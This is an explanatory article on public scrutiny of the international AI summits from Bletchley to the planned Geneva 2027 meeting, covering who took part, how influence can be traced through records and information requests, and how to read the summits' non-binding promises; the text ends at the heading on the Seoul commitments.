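# Public scrutiny of companies and governments at international AI summits

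## What the AI summits are and what they produce

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments and technology companies discuss artificial intelligence (AI) and make public promises about it. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and the next is due in Geneva in June 2027. Almost nothing that participants agree to is legally binding, and no official body checks whether they keep their promises. Researchers, journalists, legislators and civil society (organisations independent of government and business, such as rights groups, unions and campaigns) do this instead.

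### The series in order

The UK hosted the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), its purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the models it covered in 2023 are far behind those of 2026. The summit's main product was a declaration, which at these summits means a non-binding text that governments endorse. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and resolved to cooperate on understanding the risks. New Zealand added its name almost a year later.

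The second day at Bletchley was for a smaller group. Leaders of ten countries and the EU, but not China, met the heads of AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The chair issued a separate statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

South Korea and the UK ran the second summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024, mostly online. Its themes were safety, innovation and inclusivity, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). Ten countries and the EU agreed the leaders' text, which the Australian government republished as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A wider group of ministers agreed a second statement the next day. Most later scrutiny concerns the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises on managing severe risks made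 by 16 companies from China and the Middle East as well as the West. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), now lists 20 companies, with the last additions in February 2025.

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and replaced "safety" in the title with "action". The Washington think tank CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, interpreted this as a turn towards adopting and investing in AI. Britain had capped attendance at its summit at 100 people, whereas Paris drew more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. France announced over €109 billion of investment, and governments endorsed a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. A British spokesperson said the text was too vague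 on global governance and said too little about national security, while the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. A note at the head of the text in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) limits the statement to non-military uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits.

India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the first of the series in the Global South. Its themes were "People, Planet and Progress" (Daily Excelsior, *Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments’*, 2026). The summit produced the New Delhi Declaration, which both the United States and China endorsed, as well as two voluntary commitments by AI companies and a government forecast of more than $200 billion in investment (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*,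 Fortune, 2026).

Signatories, the states or companies whose names officially appear under a text, are hard to count. For Paris, The Brussels Times reported 58 countries in *Paris Summit* (2025), while CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs. For New Delhi, the Indian ministry gave 88 countries and organisations on 21 February 2026 and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, as the news agency IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). A copy on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 89 names, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. These figures may all be correct, because some names are added late and some counts include organisations while others include only countries. A number of signatories is therefore hard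 to interpret without a date and a definition of who is counted.

Switzerland will host the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the hosts plan a series of preparatory events and consultations called the "Road to Geneva". The United Arab Emirates is to host the next summit in 2028.

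### How a summit comes about

The AI summits began without a treaty and still have no organisation behind them. Usually states first create an organisation by agreement, and its secretariat then calls the meetings, as with the UN climate conferences. According to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from a research group at Oxford, the host decides whom to invite, sets the agenda and has the final say over what the summit is meant to deliver. Each summit's focus has therefore followed the host's national priorities more than any theme of the series. An update eighteen months later (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) found little change, with governance still informal, the host still setting the agenda and the secretariat still ad hoc.

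The choice of Geneva shows how informal the process is. In January 2026 the Swiss government confirmed that it wanted to host, said the funding was in place and left the final decision to the summit in New Delhi, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Three weeks later the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, told a session of leaders there that Switzerland was ready, as Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Swiss government made the decisions after that. In August it set the strategic direction and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the summit. It estimated that the main event would cost about 6 million Swiss francs and promised that sponsors' money would not influence the agenda or the political outcomes, according to the Swiss Federal Council's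 *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

Governments negotiate much of a declaration before the summit opens, so anyone outside government who first reads it on the day of its release sees it only after the negotiation has ended. The Council of the European Union recorded in *End of Written Procedure* (2025) that all the delegations of EU member states had voted to endorse the Paris statement by the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before that summit opened. Before the New Delhi summit, the Council's secretariat sent delegations a revised draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which left the number of countries blank and carried a marking that restricted its circulation.

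A new host therefore has no duty to report on the last summit, though it may choose to. One summit can still set work for the next, as when the Seoul commitments came with a plan for companies to present their risk management frameworks in Paris. But nobody was responsible for holding the companies to that plan, and according to CSIS, none of them presented a framework on the Paris stage, although many had met their commitments. They talked about innovation and new products instead.

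Velasco, Martinet and colleagues credited this looseness with part of the summits' early success. They argued that a host that can shape a summit to its own needs will put its head of government behind it, and that this prestige helps to draw promises out of companies. Organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the memo, so the group was well informed, though perhaps also inclined to be kind. Even they conceded that the looseness made the summits inconsistent from one meeting to the next.

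### Five kinds of product

AI summits produce five kinds of output. People call all of them "commitments", but they differ a good deal in who owes what to whom.

**Government declarations** are only politically binding on the governments that endorse them. The Council of the European Union filed the Paris statement as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument. A government can visibly keep a declaration only where the text specifies a definite act. At Bletchley, the participants looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and they did. At Seoul, 27 nations undertook to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, as the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Such a threshold is an agreed point at which a model's abilities become too dangerous without safeguards. Publishing a set of thresholds would count as keeping that promise. By contrast, it is hard to name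 an event that would show a government had broken an undertaking to make AI "human-centric".

**Company commitments** apply only to the companies on the list. They are voluntary, so a company that breaks one faces embarrassment but no legal penalty under the commitment itself, though a law may separately require the same conduct. The main example is the Seoul commitments, which require each company to publish a safety framework explaining which risks it tests for, which levels of risk it would not accept and what it does when a model comes near them. Anybody can check whether a company has published one. The companies also promised, as the UK government put it in its press release, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate the risks. This promise is more important but much harder to check, because a company's internal decision not to build something may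 leave no public trace.

One of the New Delhi commitments is also easier to check than the other. Companies are to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, and a reader can look for the publication. They are also to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultural contexts, with "flexibility" in the choice of methods, as Global Government Forum reported in *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. A company could do quite modest testing and fairly say that it had complied.

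The party that announces a **money pledge** is often not the one that will pay. A minister or president adds up what investors have said and presents the total. Only the investor could be bound to pay, and only by a contract separate from the summit. A pledge is kept if the stated sum is spent on the stated thing by the stated date. At New Delhi the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion within two years. But Nolan reported that the largest single pledge, $110 billion from Reliance Industries and its telecom arm Jio, runs over seven years, and the second largest, $100 billion from Adani Group, runs until 2035. Because the total and the pledges behind it have different deadlines, anyone checking them has to work with the individual pledges.

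**New bodies and coalitions** are popular with hosts because they give a summit something to launch. In Paris, the founding members set up a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support public-interest projects and narrow digital divides, as the Deccan Chronicle reported in *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*. Any obligations fall on the founders and depend on the charter and budget they give the body. The launch itself is little evidence of success; staff, funds in hand and work that outsiders have used, a year or two later, would be better evidence. The commitment was weaker still at New Delhi, where the endorsing governments only took note, in the declaration, of several of the voluntary platforms and networks.

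**Scientific reports** are the last kind. After Bletchley, an international panel of experts formed under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to assess what advanced AI can do and what risks it brings. It published its first full report in January 2025 and its second, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a year later, according to the law firm Wiggin (2026). The panel must produce a sound report with support from the governments that commissioned it. Publishing that report fulfills both obligations, and no government has to act on the findings.

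### Forums that are easy to confuse with the series

Several other bodies hold meetings on AI, sometimes in the same building. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met on 6 and 7 July 2026, also at Palexpo in Geneva. It is based on a General Assembly resolution and is open to all 193 member states. Its second session will be in New York in May 2027. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) discusses it alongside the other meetings of that summer. The G7, a group of rich democracies, discusses AI among many other subjects, and its leaders had lunch with AI executives at Évian in June 2026. China's World AI Conference in Shanghai is a national event that combines an industry exhibition with diplomacy. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish it. The UN has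 its own scientific panel on AI, which is separate from the panel behind the International AI Safety Report, although Bengio co-chairs it as well.

### Why outsiders do the checking

The official bodies that could check whether summit promises are kept all have some reason not to. A host wants its summit to look like a success, and by the time the promises fall due, the next host has its own programme. Companies can report on themselves, but then they choose what to report. Several governments have AI safety or security institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. But these institutes focus on the models, and they belong to governments that have made summit promises of their own. At a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants generally agreed that independent evaluation is needed beyond these institutes. In *Collective Stewardship*,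 the Global Network Initiative describes asking regional groups from civil society, research, business and government what accountability mechanisms would make summit commitments meaningful.

In the meantime, several kinds of observer share the work of scrutiny, though no one assigned it to them. Trackers list who promised what and whether the promised document or programme has appeared. Academic scorers break each commitment into narrow questions and grade companies' published material against them. Rights groups tend to ask who took part and whose concerns were dropped from the text. Legislators can question ministers on the record and press companies in public letters. Journalists can obtain material that was not meant to be published, or call a company and ask for a missing report.

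## Finding out who took part and who had influence

People can take part in an AI summit at five levels, and each usually brings more influence over the outcome than the one before it:

1. Being in the building, which gives a chance to meet people but no formal say.
2. Speaking, on a public panel or in a closed session with ministers.
3. Sitting in a working group that prepares proposals before the summit.
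4. Setting the agenda, and so deciding what the summit discusses at all.
5. Drafting the text that governments endorse.

A host and its critics can disagree about how open a summit was without either being wrong, because the host counts who attended while the critics consider who influenced the agenda and the final text. Formal roles are also only a rough guide to influence. A chief executive may skip every panel and working group and still privately make a request to the minister who approves the agenda.

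No public record covers all five levels, so anyone who wants to establish influence has to piece it together from several.

### Attendee lists

An attendee list shows who was present, but the host decides when to release it. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Byline Times (2023) reported that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had declined to name the 100 or so guests and had called this "entirely normal" for such a summit. The government published the names of the organisations by 31 October, the day before the summit opened, which was too late for anyone left out to do much about it.

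Civil society groups were only part of the largest category on the official list, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). That category, "academia and civil society", has 46 organisations, compared with 40 from industry, 27 governments and 7 multilateral organisations. Seventeen of the 46 are universities or parts of universities, including three from Oxford. Another is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British state research funder. Cohere for AI is the research arm of a company also listed under industry. None of the 46 is a trade union.

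Two days before the summit, many of the missing organisations published an open letter to the Prime Minister, described in Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). The signatories included union confederations representing tens of millions of workers, and rights groups such as Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International, none of which was on the guest list. Twelve invited organisations and individuals agreed with them in AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*. They said that the government had invited only a "small subset" of the civil society groups working on AI, and that their own views could not replace those of the communities AI affects.

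Matt Clifford, who helped to plan the summit, said that few people were invited because the venue was small and the meeting was meant to be focused, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). These are fair reasons for a short guest list, but they do not explain why it included 40 industry bodies and no union. Half of the industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), and 18 of the 34 technology companies among them were large, established firms.

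The official list for the second summit, the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has only 9 academic and civil society organisations and 18 from industry. That is one academic or civil society organisation for every two from industry, compared with slightly more than one for each at Bletchley. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes the invitation list as the same for both summits, which may be true of the governments but doesn't match the published lists of other participants.

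The Bletchley and Seoul lists are not strictly comparable. The British government last updated the Bletchley list before that summit and the Seoul list three weeks after the Seoul summit. The leaders' session at Seoul took place online, though the ministers met in person the next day. The categories are also inconsistent, with the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, listed under academia for Bletchley and among the companies for Seoul. Anyone comparing summits should therefore sort the names again by one rule instead of copying the official totals, although doing so hardly changes the result in this case.

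Even a complete list of organisations does not show how many people each one sent, which sessions they could enter or whether anyone listened to them.

### Programmes, committees and registers

Programmes and published remarks show who spoke. Amba Kak is the executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. According to the institute's *Global Leaders Commit to Pre-Deployment AI Safety Testing*, she was one of three civil society representatives "at the summit table" at Bletchley. On the second day she warned government leaders and company executives that a handful of private actors were entrenching their dominance over the economy and social institutions (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). She was not persuaded that speaking there amounted to influence, and in the institute's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited,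 but Meaningful, Progress* she described "complete industry capture" of the conversation about AI.

A programme is also of limited use if it comes out late. Szczepanski (2025) reported in *Culture at the IA summit* that six days before the Paris summit, nobody outside the organising team knew who would sit on its round table on creative work or what they would discuss.

Membership lists of committees and working groups show whom the host consulted in advance, but not which of their proposals it used. Descriptions of the same committee can differ, so the actual list of members is worth finding. France's foreign ministry described the Paris steering committee as bringing together some 30 countries and international institutions, and a reader who saw only that description would conclude that it had no other members. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan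 and colleagues, 2026) calls it a multistakeholder body, meaning one that includes people from outside government. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, was also a member.

The best public evidence of who influenced a summit's agenda is often what the host published while preparing the summit. The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records that formal engagement began in early September 2023. Clifford and Jonathan Black, the Prime Minister's two representatives, started discussions with other countries and with leading AI companies. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, held a roundtable for civil society groups. The countries, companies and civil society groups all had some contact with the government two months before the summit, but a group that attends one roundtable has less opportunity to shape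 an agenda than a company in continuing talks with the people who run the summit. How much less depends on what was said, which a government summary does not include.

Registers of ministers' meetings can show contacts that a summit host does not advertise. Each entry in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT ministerial meetings, October to December 2025* (2026) gives the minister, the date, the other party and the purpose, usually in one line. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, met the computing company CoreWeave on 21 October 2025 "To discuss AI infrastructure". The entry does not record what the company wanted. The department updated this register on 24 March 2026, a month after the New Delhi summit, so a register may be of little help to someone who wants to raise a lobbying contact before a summit opens.

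Companies lobby officials as well as ministers, so records of ministers' meetings show only some of the lobbying. UKTN's *IBM, Scale AI, Deep Science Ventures* (2024) used the British department's records of its staff's external meetings to show that Google, Meta, Tencent and OpenAI had been meeting senior officials. Meeting records don't prove that a company changed a summit text, but they provide the date and two names needed for a useful request for documents.

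### What information requests have yielded

Freedom of information laws let anyone ask a public body for documents it holds. Requests about the summits have produced solid facts on cost and attendance, but much less on who argued for what.

The wording of a request can matter more than its subject. In September 2024 somebody asked the British department for the selection criteria, the budget and the names of those invited "and/or the organisations they will represent" for an invitation-only conference in San Francisco that November, a follow-up to the Seoul commitments. In *Response: Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference* (2024), the department refused to name individual invitees, because names are personal data, and did not address the organisations. The day after the reply, the requester asked for the organisations alone, and the department named more than 40 in *Response: Participation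 in the conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024).

According to the second answer, the event was limited to 90 people and was mainly for the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. Researchers qualified through a record of high-quality work on the conference's topics, and anyone else could only write to an email address. The organisations listed included several critics of the industry, among them AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute, but again no trade union. The list did not cover the signatory companies, although they were the main audience.

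Another government may hold papers that the host would rather not release. Five days after the Bletchley summit, someone asked the Scottish Government for all its correspondence about the summit, both internal and with the UK Government. It replied a month later with a 188-page file, according to the Scottish Government's *Correspondence relating to the UK Government's AI safety summit* (2024). Officials removed names and email addresses and cited exemptions for frank advice, exchanges of views, confidential communications and draft documents. These exemptions seriously hinder research on influence, because advice and drafts are the papers most likely to show who asked for a change and whether it was made.

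A requester can also ask about the people who organise a summit. In September 2024 someone asked the British department for the declarations of interest of Clifford and of Saul Klein, another adviser, describing both as shareholders in Faculty, an AI company on the Bletchley guest list. The department had said earlier that both men had declared all relevant interests to its most senior official, and in October 2024 it released part of the information requested. A shareholding is not evidence that anyone favoured the company. Declarations are meant to let outsiders judge this for themselves, but after a partial release they must still rely to some extent on trust.

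Meeting registers and document requests work best together. In April 2025 a requester took five entries from the British meetings data, including meetings with Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and asked for the briefings and the officials' notes of what was said. According to *Response: Tech Industry meetings* (2025), the department disclosed part of the material after about two months. These meetings did not concern a summit, but the same method would work for summit meetings.

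It is easier to find out what a summit cost than who influenced it. The department stated in *Response: Cost of the AI Safety Summit* (2024) that Bletchley cost it £27.7 million. The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit* reports that the Indian government had spent 65 crore rupees (650 million) on the New Delhi summit by 9 March 2026. The government gave that figure after three members of parliament asked for it in the lower house.

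*RTI reveals Rs 67 crore earned from India AI Impact Expo 2026* (Upadhyay, 2026) reports on a separate request under India's Right to Information Act, which concerned the trade exhibition held beside the summit. The state agency in charge had earned about 67 crore rupees by selling exhibition space. This was about as much as the government had so far reported spending on the whole summit. The agency said it had allocated space on a first-come, first-served basis, so the payments do not show that exhibitors bought influence over the declaration. But organisers who earn this much from exhibitors have a reason to keep them happy, and it would be useful to know which ones paid most. When asked how it had distributed the space, the agency pointed to the event's website and said it kept no other compiled data.

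Sponsor lists are similarly limited. They show who gave money or services, and perhaps at which tier, but not whether a sponsor received a speaking slot or a private meeting in return. The programme can show which sponsors spoke, but finding out about private meetings usually requires a register of meetings or a request for records.

### Paris and New Delhi

The French organisers tried harder than the British to consult people beforehand, but admission to the summit itself remained a problem. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that the Grand Palais could not hold everyone who wanted to come. She also described the summit as part of a week devoted to AI in Paris, so many people could attend something, even if not the main event.

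Civil society groups were not satisfied with this. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, attended but complained that the organisers had invited few civil society groups, especially from the global majority (roughly, Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East), and had given the platform to technology companies. Konstantinos Komaitis is harsher in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), where he found that tickets were extremely difficult for civil society organisations to get. He also found that governments did not deal directly with other participants on the first day, then met behind closed doors on the second, and that only governments contributed to the final text. CSIS had the impression that industry and everyone else were at two separate summits, with much of the discussion of frontier risks taking place at side events.

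Side events have accompanied the series from the start. The AI Fringe ran alongside the 2023 Bletchley summit, with partners from civil society, academia and industry. It aimed to give a platform to communities that such discussions usually leave out, and it included a People's Panel on AI. Events like these let more people speak, but the speakers have no part in settling the wording governments agree on unless officials come to listen and take their points back.

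India did the most to widen access to its summit. The best account of access there is by Hickok and colleagues. Two of them work for the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition of companies, academics and rights groups, and two work for its partner, the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. Before the summit, the Indian government set up working groups and expert engagement groups, and it accredited events. It admitted the general public to the summit and included civil society sessions in the main programme. GNI and its partner held their own side event for over 400 people from civil society, universities, companies and governments.

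Civil society could not attend on the day of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present. Hickok and colleagues argue that the organisers had granted inclusion instead of negotiating it. The exclusion illustrates their point, because a host that grants access can also withdraw it on the most important day. Protecting the heads of state might account for some restrictions, but it would not by itself explain why executives could stay.

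Academics have a similar complaint. *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, an opinion piece by Nadesalingam, an associate professor, reports that about 150 academics attended, against many hundreds of people from industry. It gives no source for these numbers, so they are rough at best. Modi held a roundtable with chief executives, and universities had nothing equivalent. The roundtable is better evidence of who had influence than the headcount, because 150 academics could have had considerable influence if a few of them had met the Prime Minister.

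India's IT ministry presented the summit's themes at a press conference, according to the Government of India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on ‘Democratizing AI’*. Together, these accounts give an uneven picture of the New Delhi summit.

| Level | What happened in New Delhi | Source | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the building | The public could attend, but civil society could not on the day of the Prime Minister's speech | Hickok and colleagues | Who decided on the exclusion, and why |
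| Speaking | Civil society had sessions in the main programme; chief executives had a roundtable with the Prime Minister | Hickok and colleagues; Nadesalingam | Whether negotiators came to the civil society sessions |
| Working groups | The government created them and put their outcomes online | Hickok and colleagues | Which proposals reached the negotiators |
| Setting the agenda | The IT ministry presented the themes | Government of India | Who suggested or lobbied for them |
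| Drafting the text | Outside contributions had no defined route into the results | Hickok and colleagues | Who asked for which changes |

Access narrowed towards the bottom of the table. Hickok and colleagues describe this as a "participation paradox", in which organisers invite civil society to speak more and more often but still keep it out of agenda-setting and decisions. The right-hand column also gets harder to fill in towards the bottom. Outsiders can find out who entered a building by looking at photographs or asking the people who tried to enter. To find out who asked for a phrase in a declaration, they need drafts, correspondence or an official who is willing to talk.

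### Comparing what was asked for with what came out

Another way to test for influence is to compare what people asked for with what the summit produced, regardless of who attended. A group whose requests appear in the result may have had influence even if it wasn't there, while a group that attended but had none of its requests adopted probably had little. Paris is the best summit for this comparison because its organisers systematically collected and published requests.

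Five organisations ran two consultations between September and December 2024, one for citizens and one for experts, according to *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*. The organisations were the AI and Society Institute at the École normale supérieure, the French Digital Council, the think tank The Future Society, the participation platform Make.org and a technology policy centre at the university Sciences Po.

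The citizens' consultation ran online from 16 September to 4 November. Its report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), counts 11,661 participants, who submitted 575 proposals and cast 121,325 votes, or about ten votes each. The organisers accepted 502 of the proposals as valid. Participants could vote for a proposal, against it or neutrally, and the organisers sorted the proposals by the results:

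- With more than 60% of votes in favour, a proposal entered the "consensus zone".
- With fewer than 60% in favour and more than 15% against, it entered the "controversy zone".
- With more than 60% of votes against, or more than 40% neutral, the organisers set it aside.

To bring out the clearest cases, they then kept only the consensus-zone proposals with over 63% in favour, and the controversy-zone proposals with under 55% in favour and over 20% against. They grouped similar proposals into 15 popular ideas and 9 controversial ones.

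The popular ideas were mostly about control, such as monitoring the spread of AI, limiting it to specific uses, strengthening the law, labelling AI-generated content, and protecting personal data and artists' work. Stopping the use of AI altogether and making it more accessible to everyone were both controversial. The largest group of proposals, 56 for using AI to simplify administrative procedures, was also controversial. The number of people who propose an idea is evidently a poor guide to how many support it, so the votes were useful.

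These results do not measure public opinion, because the participants were self-selected. The report compares participants with the general population using data from the French statistics office, which suggests that the organisers had mainly a French public in mind. In it, the organisers promised only to analyse the results and submit them to the summit's working groups. This gave citizens some input, at the third level of the five-level scale.

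The Future Society ran the experts' consultation, which drew on over 200 people from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. Its *Citizens and Experts Unite* sets out five priorities: global governance, shared safety standards, education, the environment and uses of AI in the public interest. The experts' requests included a report card on companies' commitments, clear thresholds for oversight, a task force on disruption to jobs, and a "GreenAI Leaderboard" with mandatory efficiency standards. They also wanted new mechanisms to make participation by civil society and the Global South meaningful.

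After the summit, The Future Society compared the outcome with the consultation's recommendations and found that the summit had met 55% of them. A percentage like this is hard to use without the number of recommendations met in full, because it depends on how much partial delivery counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a consultation makes 20 recommendations, and that a summit delivers 6 in full and 10 in part and ignores 4. The score is 55% if partial delivery counts for half a point, 30% if it counts for nothing, and 80% if it counts as much as full delivery.

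Recommendations also differ in how easily they can be checked and whether they were achievable. Anyone can check whether a leaderboard exists, but whether a mechanism has made participation "meaningful" is a matter of judgement, and a generous scorer could count a single panel. Some requests, such as mandatory efficiency standards, could not be met by a non-binding statement. A score that gives every recommendation the same weight does not reflect these differences.

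The Future Society also scored the results of a consultation it had helped to run in partnership with the summit. This could bias the score in either direction, even if the scoring was honest. An organisation that has promised thousands of people that their views will count would like to show that they did, while one that wants more from the next summit has a reason to find gaps. The usual remedy is to publish the judgement on each recommendation with the evidence for it, and to have someone unconnected with the consultation score the same list.

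A match between a request and a result does not prove influence either. One popular idea in the citizens' consultation included regular reports on AI modelled on those of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. The first full International AI Safety Report came out two months after the report on the consultation. But governments had started that work after Bletchley, long before any citizen voted, so the consultation cannot have caused it.

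Failed requests can be easier to interpret. Protecting intellectual property and artists' work was also among the 15 popular ideas, and the organisers had planned a charter on AI developers' respect for copyright. Szczepanski reported that they had dropped it by 4 February 2025. One of the French president's advisers considered copyright too "Franco-French" a subject. The request failed even though it was public, popular and in line with the host's own plan. A register of meetings might help to establish who, if anyone, persuaded the organisers to drop the charter.

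Evidence that a request had influence is stronger if the request was made on a known date, was missing from earlier plans and then appeared in the result, preferably in similar words. In a plausible case from Paris, Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* reports that the coalition's own guidelines informed a pledge on AI in the workplace. The coalition has an incentive to claim credit, but readers can compare the guidelines with the pledge, so the claim is far easier to check than a general statement that civil society "shaped the conversation". It also fits the pattern of access, since Partnership on AI had a seat on the steering committee.

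### Whether civil society should attend at all

Civil society groups might do better to stay away from the summits if access rarely gives them influence. In *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, published by AI Now a month before the New Delhi summit, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) ask, "Should we even engage?" They have doubts partly because the summits' organisation is opaque, the channels for participation are often a box-checking exercise, and the second day has consistently gone to closed conversations between government and industry, with very few people from civil society present.

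They also object that a summit may distract civil society from organising for the fights over AI it can win, which in their view are mostly national or local, for instance over data centres. Voluntary promises can also create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before, and a rights group that sits in the audience when a company makes such a promise may lend the promise some respectability.

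Yet Deshmukh and colleagues do not recommend a boycott. They value the summits as a chance to contest how people talk about AI. Bletchley's focus on future catastrophe, for example, provoked heated debate about harms already happening, and the Paris theme of public-interest AI gave civil society an opening to raise competition and the market power of the largest companies. Deshmukh and colleagues hoped to use New Delhi in the same way. An organisation does not necessarily need to be admitted to a summit to do this, because it can publish its arguments while the world's press is focused on AI.

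Hickok and colleagues are just as critical of the record but draw a different conclusion. In their view, civil society has little influence because it meets separately from the people who decide. They want "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together, instead of civil society panels alongside a closed government meeting. They point to internet governance bodies such as the Internet Governance Forum, which have long included people from outside government. (The other reforms that they and similar groups propose belong with the questions to put to the next host.) GNI is itself a coalition of companies, academics and rights groups, so it has experience with the model it recommends and an obvious preference for it.

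Much of the disagreement is about how much a group would gain from a place in the negotiations. If the final text binds nobody, even a group that gets its preferred sentence into it gains little, and AI Now's preference for national law and local campaigns makes sense. If summit language is later used in laws, standards or company policies, an early say in it could be valuable. Mixed sessions could also make weak promises look as if civil society had approved them, a risk that AI Now's argument brings out. A group could reduce this risk by publishing its requests before the session and what it got afterwards. Anyone could then apply the comparison between requests and results to that group too.

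The answer may also differ between organisations. A large institute can send someone to Geneva without giving up much else, but for a small group in Nairobi or Manila, the trip could take up a good part of the year's budget for international work. Hickok and colleagues expect that participation from the global majority might fall when the summit moves to Switzerland. They also note that late decisions about hosts make it hard to plan or raise money. If such groups stay away, it may simply be because they could not afford to come.

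### The case for having companies in the room

Companies develop nearly all the most capable AI models, and only they can promise to test those models in a certain way or to withhold one that is too dangerous. At a summit without them, governments could still make promises about companies, but ordinary legislation already serves that purpose. Velasco and colleagues count the Seoul commitments among the early achievements of the summit series. Critics of the summits nevertheless often treat the presence of companies as a problem in itself. Before the Paris summit, Amnesty International (2025) urged governments not to let corporate interests sway them at the expense of the people whom AI harms most.

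Even AI Now's paper supports part of this argument. Deshmukh and colleagues observe that chief executives come to these summits but studiously ignore other international forums on AI. Someone who wants to question a chief executive in front of heads of government has few other places to do so. Kak used such an opportunity at Bletchley.

However, this argument justifies a smaller role than companies have sometimes had. To make a promise, a company needs to attend and speak, and to make a realistic one, it may need to explain in a working group what is technically possible. It does not need to choose the summit's themes or help write the standards by which others will judge it. In their statement at Bletchley, the civil society guests objected that companies should not be allowed to "assign and mark" their own homework. A company's name on an attendee list is therefore not evidence of anything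 improper. Evidence that the company helped set the agenda or draft the text would be more serious, but it is the hardest evidence about the summits to obtain.

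## Reading what was promised

The final texts of summits are public, so it is much easier to find out what the participants promised than who influenced them. But press reports sometimes get the promises wrong. When India announced a set of commitments made by companies, The Statesman's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) reported that the participating nations had agreed to them. An article on Nordot, a news platform, reported that "trusted actors", possibly including governments, would define the danger levels in the Seoul commitments. In the text, the companies define these levels themselves and only take input from others. Anyone who wants to hold a company or a government to its promise therefore has to read the original.

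### Six questions

Most of what matters in a promise comes out in the answers to six questions:

1. Who promises? The minister who announces a promise is often not the one who has to keep it.
2. What is the verb? A company that "will" do something, or "commits" to it, has to do it. One that "aims", "aspires" or "will work" to do it only has to try. A government that "recognises" or "notes" something does not have to do anything, and in UN practice "taking note" of a document implies neither approval nor disapproval.
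3. What exactly will they do? Publishing a document is a definite act, but being "responsible" is not.
4. By when? Without a date, a company that has done nothing can always reply that it is still working on it.
5. What evidence will show it? The best evidence is something outsiders can see without the promiser's help.
6. Which exception releases the promiser? Some exceptions are obvious, such as "as appropriate". Others are in the definitions, which can put a whole product outside the promise.

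A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. For example, a company that "commits to continue exploring" safer designs has used a firm verb but promised almost nothing.

### The Seoul commitments

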